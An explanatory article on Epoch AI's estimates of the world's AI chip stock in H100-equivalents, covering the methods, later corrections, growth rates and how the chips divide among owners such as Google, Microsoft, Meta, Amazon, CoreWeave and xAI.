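# Epoch AI's estimates of the world's AI chips and who owns them

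## What is counted, and the first estimates of 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI is a research institute that studies where artificial intelligence is heading and publishes open databases on AI models, chips and data centers. Since 2024 its researchers have estimated how many AI chips the major manufacturers have sold, the total computing power of those chips, and which companies and countries hold them. An AI chip here means a data center processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit).

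Counts of AI chips matter because the chips supply compute, the computing capacity for training and running AI models. *AI Chip Sales*, the database at the center of Epoch AI's later work, treats the quantity of chips and its growth as a key factor in how much research, training and deployment AI developers can do. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) argues that a count also helps governments judge their competitive position and plan their electrical grids, but that they increasingly lack the data because private companies now own most of the large systems.

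Chip makers do not consistently disclose how many units they sell, and buyers often prefer to hide their purchases from competitors. Epoch's researchers therefore estimate the numbers from figures that companies do publish, mainly revenue, and fill the gaps with reported prices, analysts' estimates and evidence about particular data centers.

### A common unit

Epoch counts chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), because a raw count would give a 2020 processor the same weight as a 2025 one. The unit is named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert, Epoch divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Eight-bit numbers are a coarse format, but precise enough for much AI work. Epoch uses "dense" speeds rather than the higher ones that manufacturers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

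Epoch AI estimates, for example, that Nvidia sold 147,645 A100s, the H100's predecessor, in the first quarter of 2022. The figure covers only February and March, because Nvidia's fiscal year starts at the end of January. An A100 performs about 32% as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the batch counts as 46,554 H100e, with a 90% interval of 35,763 to 60,376. Epoch calculates such intervals with a Monte Carlo model, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and reports the 5th to 95th percentiles of the results.

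The unit is based on specifications on paper, so it can understate or overstate a chip's usefulness. Epoch's data gives Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale in China, a weight of 0.15 H100e, but Pilz and colleagues note that its fast memory lets it match the H100 on some inference work (running finished models). AMD's MI300X has a weight of 1.3 H100e, but they cite the semiconductor analysts SemiAnalysis, who judged it less useful than the H100 for large-scale training because its software lagged behind Nvidia's.

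### Sold, running, owned, used, located

Epoch AI's main totals add up all tracked AI chip sales since 2022, without subtracting chips that have since failed or gone out of service. The number of chips running at any moment is lower, because some new chips have not yet been installed and some old ones are no longer in use.

Because so much compute is rented, the amount a company owns can differ from the amount it uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google's own chips serve its AI lab, Google DeepMind, as well as the rest of the company and outside cloud customers, according to Epoch AI. Even if Google owns the most compute, its total is therefore a poor guide to how much Google DeepMind can use.

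A country's share of the world's chips depends on whether the count goes by site, owner or user. A data center in one country may belong to a company with headquarters in another, and its customers can log in from almost anywhere.

### October 2024: dividing up Nvidia's sales

*Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) estimated how many Nvidia chips and TPUs the largest American technology companies owned in mid-2024. The estimate started from Nvidia's data center revenue, which was $111 billion over the ten quarters from February 2022 to July 2024. Epoch AI estimated that 80 to 85% of this revenue, or about $90 billion, came from AI chips and the rest from networking equipment.

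To turn dollars into chips, You and Owen made a drastic simplification. They treated every chip sold in the first four quarters as an A100 costing $10,000 to $15,000, and every later one as an H100 costing $20,000 to $40,000. With the middle of each range, the early revenue yields about 0.9 million A100s, worth 0.3 million H100e, and the later revenue about 2.7 million H100s. The sum matches their published figure of roughly 3 million. (They compared chips by 16-bit speed, which gives almost the same ratio for the A100.)

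The simplification caused little error. Epoch's quarterly data, published in January 2026, separates the chip models and adds up to about 2.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips by the end of June 2024, or about 2.9 million by the end of July if a third of the next quarter is included. Both calculations start from Nvidia's revenue, so their agreement mainly supports the early assumptions about prices and chip models.

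Splitting the total among buyers was harder because Nvidia's filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers but not their names, and some of those customers are resellers. You and Owen compared the filings with Bloomberg's data on what large technology companies spent on Nvidia products. They also had Nvidia's statement that large cloud providers accounted for 45% of its data center revenue in the quarter ending July 2024. They assumed that the largest buyer accounted for 12 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, and the smallest of the four buyers they estimated for 5 to 12%.

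Estimating Google's chips required a different method, because Google designed TPUs for its own data centers and published no sales figures. SemiAnalysis had reported in September 2024 that Google ran "millions" of TPUs in data centers drawing more than 1 gigawatt of power. If the whole fleet matched the computing per watt of the TPU v4, which was already several years old, that power would support the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s. Newer TPUs do more per watt, so the true number could well be higher. Epoch AI's You and Owen combined this figure with TPU production estimates from TechInsights, another research firm, which were based on the revenue of Broadcom, Google's chip supplier, and of memory makers.

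Voronoi, a data visualization site, reproduces the central results for mid-2024:

| Company | Estimated holdings (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Google (all of Alphabet) | 1,240,000 |
| Microsoft | 660,000 |
| Meta | 400,000 |
| Amazon | 290,000 |

Voronoi's caption attributes 320,000 of Google's total to TPUs. That cannot be right if the TPUs alone matched 650,000 H100s. The 320,000 is more likely Google's stock of Nvidia chips. The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* correctly reported at the time that Google's TPUs were equivalent to at least 600,000 H100s and that Microsoft was Nvidia's largest customer.

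These are central figures, and each company's actual Nvidia holdings could be higher or lower by a factor of about 1.7, because there is twofold uncertainty about both the buyer's share and the H100's price. By that rough calculation, Microsoft's 660,000 could be anywhere from 400,000 to 1.1 million. Google's lead over Microsoft was therefore likely but not certain, and the order of Meta and Amazon was even less certain.

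You and Owen also left out every chip maker except Nvidia and Google, which may have made their estimate for Amazon much too low. Leaving out AMD mattered little, because its AI chip revenue had reached only about 4% of Nvidia's. They found no public evidence that Amazon had deployed its own Trainium chips on a large scale, but Epoch AI has since estimated that Amazon added about 1.5 million Trainium and Inferentia chips during 2024, or about 530,000 H100e. These figures are among Epoch AI's least certain, but if even half of those chips had arrived by mid-2024, the early estimate missed nearly half of Amazon's compute.

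### February 2025: Nvidia's installed computing power

In February 2025 Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips supplied about 4 million H100e of computing power in total at the end of 2024, and that this had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019 (90% interval: 2.2 to 2.5). Chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, provided 77% of the total. Unlike the October figures, this estimate counted chips in operation and allowed for chips being retired.

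The method combined two incomplete records. Nvidia's financial reports gave the total spent on its chips but not which models were bought. Epoch's own list of AI data centers gave the chip models, quantities and dates when they began operating, but covered only about a fifth of the spending. The researchers priced the listed chips, assuming that a model's price fell 30% a year, and shifted Nvidia's revenue forward by three months to allow for installation. They then scaled up the number of listed chips in each quarter until their total price matched the revenue. This step assumes that data centers missing from the list had the same mix of models as those on it.

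Finally, the researchers subtracted chips that had probably failed. They assumed lifespans averaging five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, because the evidence conflicted. A study of 18,688 older Nvidia GPUs implied one failure per 2.9 years of a chip's operation, while Meta's records from training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s implied one per nine years. Many of these failures are repairable, so both figures probably understate how long a chip lasts.

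The assumed average lifespan of a chip barely affected the growth rate, which was 2.3-fold a year with either three or nine years, while the total varied between about 3 and 4 million H100e. Lifespan had little effect on growth because, at that rate, the entire stock of three years ago equals only a twelfth of today's. For the same reason, Epoch could later stop subtracting retired chips without much distortion.

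The published interval for the stock, equivalent to roughly 3.6 to 4.7 million H100e, understates the uncertainty because it accounts only for variation in which data centers are in the list. Changing the assumed fall in prices or the installation delay gave totals of 3 to 5 million.

### April 2025: 500 supercomputers

The third estimate started from individual supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues, including researchers at Epoch, released *Trends in AI Supercomputers* in April 2025 with a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 onward. They counted the AI chips on a single campus as one supercomputer if the chips together had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when they began operating.

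To find the systems, the researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" over successive 12-day windows. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages, from which OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out about 2,500 possible systems. The researchers checked these by hand. They also added machines from existing lists, including the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

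Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, doubling every nine months. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion.

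Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. In March 2025, about 75% of the computing power in the dataset was in the United States and about 15% was in China.

All of these shares come from a sample that Pilz and colleagues estimated covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. The sample covered some companies much better than others, which made the shares inaccurate. It contained 149,000 of the 350,000 H100s that Meta had reportedly acquired by the end of 2024, but only 8,000 of the 170,000 that Google had reportedly acquired that year. Meta therefore had nearly 19 times as many H100s as Google in the dataset, when the reported ratio was about two to one. The dataset also included less than 4% of Google's TPUs.

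The paper therefore does not analyze how computing power was divided among individual companies or chip types, though it mentions in passing which Nvidia chips dominated the dataset in each period. It does analyze the split between public and private owners, because the shift was large and the likely bias would understate it. Governments announce their machines more readily than companies do, so the true private share was probably higher.

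They kept the country shares because they had an outside check. The market research firm IDC had estimated China's total 16-bit computing power for each year from 2020 to 2024, and the dataset captured 10 to 20% of it, in line with its worldwide coverage. This check supports a large American lead more strongly than it supports the exact figure of 15% for China. The dataset covered 20% of China's computing power in 2024, and if worldwide coverage was nearer 10%, it overstated China's share by up to a factor of two. But it contained almost none of the chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, which would make it understate China's share. The researchers could not tell whether an earlier rise in that share, to about 40% at the start of 2022, was real.

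The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. Measured by 16-bit speed, the American systems in the dataset had nearly five times the computing power of the Chinese ones. Measured in H100e, they had almost eight times as much (850,000 against 110,000), probably because the conversion to H100e cuts the weight given to chips without an 8-bit mode by about half.

Epoch AI later renamed the dataset "GPU clusters" and has since retired it, directing readers to a newer database of AI data centers.

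By the spring of 2025, there were public estimates of Nvidia's sales and of Google's TPUs, along with a partial list of the world's large clusters, but no total that covered every major chip maker. Adding the three together would have counted many Nvidia chips more than once, and chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei appeared only in the partial list, if at all. In January 2026, Epoch published a dataset covering all five companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e.

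## Counting the chips sold: the world total in 2026

The January 2026 *AI Chip Sales* dataset covers chips totaling more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI estimated that these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts at full power, about twice the average consumption of New York City. A data center typically draws about twice as much power as the chips inside it, because servers, networks and buildings also use electricity.

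By late January the dataset's quarterly rows, which Epoch AI publishes in full, added up to about 18 million H100e:

| Chip maker | H100e (millions) | Share | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 | 63% | February 2022 to October 2025 |
| Google | 3.1 | 17% | November 2022 to early November 2025 |
| Amazon | 1.9 | 10% | 2024 and 2025 |
| AMD | 1.0 | 6% | January 2024 to September 2025 |
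| Huawei | 0.7 | 4% | 2024 and 2025 |

In a later version of its methodology, which cites company disclosures from March 2026, Epoch AI gives a total of about 20 million H100e, counting sales only through the end of 2025. More than 10 million of those were sold in 2025. Much of the increase probably comes from Nvidia's sales in the last weeks of that year, which the January data lacked. Nvidia was then selling about 0.8 million H100e a month.

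### Nvidia: from revenue to chips

Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the total, so the total's accuracy depends largely on the Nvidia estimate. Epoch AI starts with the "compute" revenue that Nvidia reports every quarter, which leaves out most networking equipment. This revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the one ending January 2025, and the nine months to October 2025 brought in another $111.0 billion. A little of this revenue comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch treats 95 to 99% of it as hardware sales.

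Epoch next splits each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia does not consistently publish this split, but its executives give many clues when they present earnings. For example, they said that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the following quarter. Epoch merges models it cannot separate, such as the H100 and the H200, its successor with more memory. It leaves out the L40, a less powerful data center chip with little published sales information.

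Epoch then divides the revenue for each model by an estimated price. It uses these ranges:

| Chip | Assumed price |
|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000 to $15,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000 to $35,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000 to $30,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $33,000 to $42,000 |
| B300 (later Blackwell) | $38,000 to $49,000 |

These prices come from press reports, analysts and remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and they do not all cover the same hardware. Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. SemiAnalysis priced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at $3.2 to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, but part of that pays for networking. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, and the other server parts raise its compute revenue per chip. Epoch AI did not model the server market in detail and widened its price ranges instead.

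For example, the $11 billion of early Blackwell revenue corresponds to roughly 300,000 chips at about $37,000 each. About 70% of that fiscal quarter fell in 2024, and Epoch spreads sales evenly over a quarter, so the dataset lists 201,198 B200s for the last three months of 2024. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, for a total of 508,000 H100e. The Monte Carlo model repeats the calculation with different revenue shares and prices, and gives a 90% interval of 172,000 to 235,000 chips. That is fairly narrow for the dataset, since Epoch AI says most of its intervals span a factor of about two.

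### How the Nvidia estimate compares with Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell "GPUs" through October of that year, excluding China. Each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon, which Huang counted separately, so the 6 million "GPUs" are 3 million chips in the usual sense. Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% more than Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% fewer.

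The Hopper result is weaker support for the method because Epoch's estimate was partly fitted to Huang's sales figure. Huang also said that the 4 million chips had earned $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch's split of Nvidia's revenue assigned about $126 billion to them, which at $25,000 each would mean 5 million chips. Epoch set its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 higher partly because of Huang's figure. It describes no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15% gap is a better guide to the method's accuracy.

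Epoch says the gap may exist because it assigned too much revenue to Hopper, set Blackwell prices too high, or underestimated how many of the cheaper Blackwell versions Nvidia sold. If Huang's figures are exact and the missing chips are as fast as a B200, Epoch's model undercounts Blackwell chips by about 1.2 million H100e and overcounts Hopper chips by 0.3 million H100e. The net error would be about 8% of Nvidia's total.

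### Google: working backward from Broadcom

Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs from the accounts of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders their manufacture. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives said that 65 to 70% of this revenue came from custom AI processors and the rest from networking chips, which puts processor revenue at $8 to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, spent about $1 billion with Broadcom, so Google's share was $7 to $7.5 billion.

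For 2025, the same approach gives about $13 billion of processor revenue. Epoch assigns about 90% of this to Google, or roughly $12 billion. Google's total capital expenditure grew about 75% that year, and applying the same growth to its 2024 spending on TPUs gives a similar $12 to $13 billion.

To get a price, Epoch first estimates what each TPU costs to make. It adds up the processor silicon, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and smaller items such as power delivery and testing. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

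price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch considers margins of 50 to 65% plausible, which would put the chip's price between $2,000 and about $2,860.

Epoch estimates a production cost of $4,600 to $5,500 and a median price of $12,000 for the TPU v7, which became generally available in November 2025. Outside estimates of the v7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000. One research firm's prices for three earlier models closely match Epoch's.

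The weakest evidence is about which TPU models Broadcom shipped in each quarter. Epoch relies heavily on conversations with experts, who told its researchers that production usually switches quickly from one model to the next. A v7 costs about three times as much as the earlier v6e but has about 2.5 times the computing power, so confusing the two would badly distort the number of chips but not the H100e total. The date of the switch from the v5e to the v6e matters more to that total, because a dollar spent on the v6e bought about three times as much computing power as a dollar spent on the v5e.

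TPU shipments have since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power was 2 million H100e, double the second quarter's total and up from about 0.8 million a year earlier. That is about 2.5 H100e per chip, slightly more than a v7 provides. This fits CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, which reports that Broadcom began shipping a newer model, the TPU 8i, in its third fiscal quarter.

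Broadcom's revenue also makes the count plausible. According to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, Broadcom had $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue in that quarter. If processors were again 65% of it, and Google's share was the 78% that the bank HSBC had forecast for 2026, Google spent about $8.5 billion on processors. For 800,000 chips, that is about $10,600 each, which is within Epoch's price range for the v7.

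AMD does not report sales of its AI chips separately from those of its other data center processors. Epoch AI therefore estimates AMD's AI chip revenue from occasional company statements, such as one that this revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and divides it by analysts' price estimates to get the number of chips sold.

### Amazon: an estimate that was 1.8 times too high

Amazon builds its Trainium chips for its own data centers and does not publish a quarterly breakdown of its revenue from them. Epoch therefore used another of its datasets, *Frontier AI Data Centers*, which estimates the size of large sites from satellite images and company statements. In early January 2026, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, estimated that two Amazon sites built for the AI developer Anthropic held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, with one million in New Carlisle, Indiana, and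 the rest in Mississippi.

They then assumed that the two sites held about half of all Trainium2 chips and estimated a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. On February 5, 2026, Amazon disclosed that it had "landed" just over 1.4 million.

Both steps had contributed to the error. Epoch AI now estimates that New Carlisle had about 714,000 chips in late December. The earlier figure of 1 million matched Amazon's target for the end of the year, and the researchers had acknowledged that nobody had confirmed that those chips were running. With about 320,000 chips in Mississippi, the two sites held roughly 1 million, or nearly three quarters of Amazon's total, while the earlier estimate had assumed half. The wrong share inflated the estimate by about 40%, and the wrong count inflated it by about 25%.

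The bank Morgan Stanley had already forecast from manufacturing data that Amazon's suppliers would make only 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in 2025. You and colleagues thought this was too low because the two sites alone seemed to hold that many. The lower end of the forecast now fits Amazon's disclosure well. You and colleagues also gave too narrow a range, and wrote in a note in the January dataset that they were relatively confident the true number was above 2 million.

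Epoch has since made Amazon's figure its main evidence. It allows for an error of about 10%, because "landed" could mean delivered or running, and because the disclosure came five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch also reran the data center calculation with new assumptions, including a 60 to 90% share for Anthropic. This gave an estimate of 1.9 million chips, with Amazon's figure near the bottom of the 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

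The revision removed about 0.7 million H100e, or 4% of the world total in the January data. It changed Amazon's own figures by a much larger share. Epoch first estimated that Amazon added about 530,000 H100e in 2024, and now estimates between roughly 240,000 and 400,000. The range is still wide because Epoch does not know whether Amazon added 200,000 or 1 million of its older chips that year.

### How fast sales are growing

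In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. Epoch fitted this trend to the H100e sold in each quarter, so it measures growth in the capacity added each quarter. It is not directly comparable with the 2.3-fold rate of February 2025, which described Nvidia's installed stock since 2019.

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, October 2026) gave a lower rate of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, growth had been roughly 6-fold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a surge of demand for the new H100.

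Most of the difference between 3.3 and 2.5 comes from the starting date. In the January data, quarterly sales already rose from about 0.9 million H100e in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, or about 2.6-fold a year. The longer trend is also slightly inflated because the data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only in 2024. Epoch AI considered this effect negligible because it put the three at less than 10% of production in early 2024, but in its own table they account for about 25% of the H100e sold in the first quarter of that year.

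Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

The cumulative stock can grow at a different rate from quarterly sales. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024. If sales grew another 2.5-fold in 2026, at least 25 million H100e would be added to the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, bringing the total above 45 million by the end of the year. This is a simple extrapolation, not an Epoch estimate.

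### Missing chips, old chips and chips not yet running

Epoch AI believes the makers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this on limited research into individual companies, on supplies of memory and packaging, and on the view that a maker as large as AMD would be hard to miss. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most were probably older models, each with a small fraction of an H100's power. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It probably fell short, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in mid-2025.

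Retired chips make little difference, because chips sold before 2024 provide only about 9% of the H100e in the January data.

Installation delays matter more. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install. By late 2025, quarterly sales had reached about 4 million H100e, a fifth of the cumulative total. If chips take three months to install, as Epoch assumed in its February 2025 estimate, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were running at the end of 2025.

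### Measuring more than peak speed

Even an exact count in H100e would miss some differences between chips. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100e because their peak speeds are the same. Memory matters a lot for inference. A language model produces text in small pieces, and for each piece the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, so they often wait for data. Large models also run across many chips, which must exchange results as they work.

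Epoch responded to this problem in November 2026 with its Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as operations per second.

Li combined the index with the sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents, which work through a task in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The average H100e of capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier.

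The H100e trend therefore understates growth in the number of AI agents the world's chips can run. The new measure starts from the same sales estimates, so it does not make the chip counts any more certain.

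## Which companies own the chips, and which developers use them

In April 2026 Epoch AI divided its estimate of all AI chips sold since 2022 among their owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the most, with about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. Google's own TPUs made up almost 4 million H100e of this (90% interval: 3.1 to 4.5 million), and Nvidia chips made up the rest.

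Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five American "hyperscalers" with the largest data center businesses, together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e (millions) | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | TPU, Nvidia |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 | Nvidia, Trainium |
| Meta | 2.3 | Nvidia, AMD |
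| Chinese companies | just over 1.0 | Huawei, Nvidia |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | Nvidia |
| xAI | 0.55 | Nvidia |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 | mostly Nvidia |

The 6.9 million figure is the hyperscalers' 71% share minus Google's and Meta's chips, and the last row is the rest of the 20 million H100e sold. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips.

Epoch had earlier put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. But it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips a second time under "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e. Epoch corrected the error on April 15, 2026. Removing the duplicates raises a share of 67 or 68% to about 71%, so the correction probably explains the change.

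As of late November 2026, the ownership data still ended with the fourth quarter of 2025, and sales since then have been large. According to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, the TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone have two-fifths as much computing power as all the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025.

### Dividing up Nvidia's chips

Epoch AI assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, because it knows of no sales to anyone else. Nvidia has many more customers, and its executives regularly tell investors what share of data center revenue comes from the largest ones. Epoch starts from these statements to estimate who owns Nvidia's chips.

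For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% of this revenue to "large cloud service providers". Epoch takes the phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which had no cloud business. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia attributed slightly over 50% to its top five customers, including Meta. Meta alone accounts for more than a tenth of the revenue, so the new figure implies that the hyperscalers' share fell. Epoch lowered all five companies' shares for that quarter, to a total of 53%.

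Epoch uses analysts' estimates to split Nvidia's revenue by company. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025 and Meta at 9.3%. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, more than twice Meta's 224,000. Epoch averages such estimates and converts them to shares of data center revenue, which was about 88% of Nvidia's total. For example, Meta's average of 9.5% of total revenue becomes 11% of data center revenue.

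| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7 to 8% |

The analysts' estimates end in early 2025, so Epoch adjusted the later shares itself. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue because Meta's capital expenditure (capex), its spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, reached $72 billion in 2025. If the share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capex than in 2024, which seems unlikely because AI was presumably driving the growth in Meta's spending. With a share of 13 to 14%, the Nvidia part of Meta's capex grows slightly.

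Another Epoch calculation, which estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capex, does not support the increase. It gave about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft in 2025. The choice makes little difference, however, because two percentage points of Nvidia's 2025 sales is less than 0.2 million H100e.

Oracle's capex was about half of Meta's, which would imply a share of 6%. Epoch chose 7 to 8% because Oracle said the "vast majority" of its spending went to equipment, while it leased its data centers. At that share, Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. About half would have gone to its largest project, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Epoch estimates that 250,000 H100e were in place by September. Epoch considers this plausible, since Oracle had other AI customers.

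Shares of revenue slightly understate how many chips the hyperscalers bought, because they pay less per chip. SemiAnalysis reports that they pay 5 to 10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do. Suppose that hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d* on the price *P* that everyone else pays. The average price is then:

hP(1 − d) + (1 − h)P = P(1 − hd)

Dividing this by the hyperscalers' own price, P(1 − d), shows how many chips they get for each dollar compared with the market average:

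(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With *h* = 0.5 and a 10% discount (*d* = 0.1), the result is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. With a 5% discount, it is about 1.03. Epoch raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

Nvidia had sold about 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, including about 0.4 million sold to China through official channels. Taking Microsoft's 21% share of the remaining 12.6 million and raising it by 5% for the discount gives a rough estimate of 2.8 million. The same method gives 1.2 million for Google and 1.7 million for Meta, close to the medians of 1.2 and 1.8 million from Epoch's full model.

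For AMD's chips, Epoch relies mainly on Omdia, which estimated that Meta bought about half of all MI300X chips in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch is not confident in these shares and treats them as high-end estimates. For 2025, it assumes that Meta bought between 30% and 60% of AMD's main AI chips. AMD matters most to Meta, supplying about a fifth of its computing power.

### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

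Epoch's 90% interval for Meta's Nvidia chips is 1.4 to 2.4 million H100e, and its interval for Google's is 1.0 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI warns against comparing companies by whether their intervals overlap, so the overlap here is not a reason to think that Google may well own more Nvidia chips than Meta.

Part of the uncertainty in both intervals comes from Nvidia's total chip sales. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch thinks, both companies probably own more, and Meta is still ahead. Google can own more than Meta only if Epoch has misjudged the two companies' shares. A proper test would compare the companies within each run of the Monte Carlo model and count how often Google owned more.

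The warning applies less to comparing Google's TPUs with another company's Nvidia chips. Epoch derives those numbers from the accounts of two different suppliers, so an error in one won't necessarily appear in the other.

### CoreWeave and xAI: counting from power and buildings

CoreWeave is the largest "neocloud", a newer kind of cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. It publishes the power capacity of its data centers, and Epoch AI uses that figure to estimate how many chips the company has.

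CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. It added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, and the rest of the power goes to other equipment in the servers and network.

For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, which rose by 490 megawatts to 850. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave installed the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling a little earlier, and that each Blackwell chip needs 2,100 to 2,300 watts. That gives about 247,000 new chips and a running fleet of about 497,000, or 781,000 H100e (90% interval: 758,000 to 805,000). Including chips CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed, the estimated total it owned was about 852,000 H100e.

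As a check, Epoch calculated what CoreWeave's chips should have earned in 2025, assuming rents of $2 an hour for each Hopper chip and $3 for each Blackwell, with 80% of the capacity in use. The result was $4.9 billion, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. The match is weak evidence about the newest chips because, at those rents, the GPUs that CoreWeave already had at the end of 2024 would have earned about $3.5 billion, and more than half of the capacity added in 2025 arrived in the last quarter, too late to earn much that year.

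For xAI, Epoch counts the chips in the company's two large data centers near Memphis, Tennessee. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, and Colossus 2 had about 110,000 Blackwells, for a total of about 550,000 H100e. Epoch adds chips to this count only around the time they start running, so the count usually understates what xAI owns.

### Who the other owners are

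Epoch has no full breakdown of the "Other" category, which holds roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips. Epoch suggests that smaller neoclouds, such as Nebius, Lambda and Nscale, may own most of it. However, CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that CoreWeave is larger than the next 15 US and European neoclouds combined. If that is true of chips, those 15 own less than 0.85 million of the category's roughly 3.4 million H100e, and most of the rest must belong to neoclouds elsewhere, very small neoclouds or other kinds of buyers.

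Some chips may belong to what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own. These projects accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, and many of their owners are neoclouds. Scientific laboratories and businesses that run their own models also buy chips. Tesla reported having 120,000 H100e for AI training in September 2025.

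### Who uses the chips

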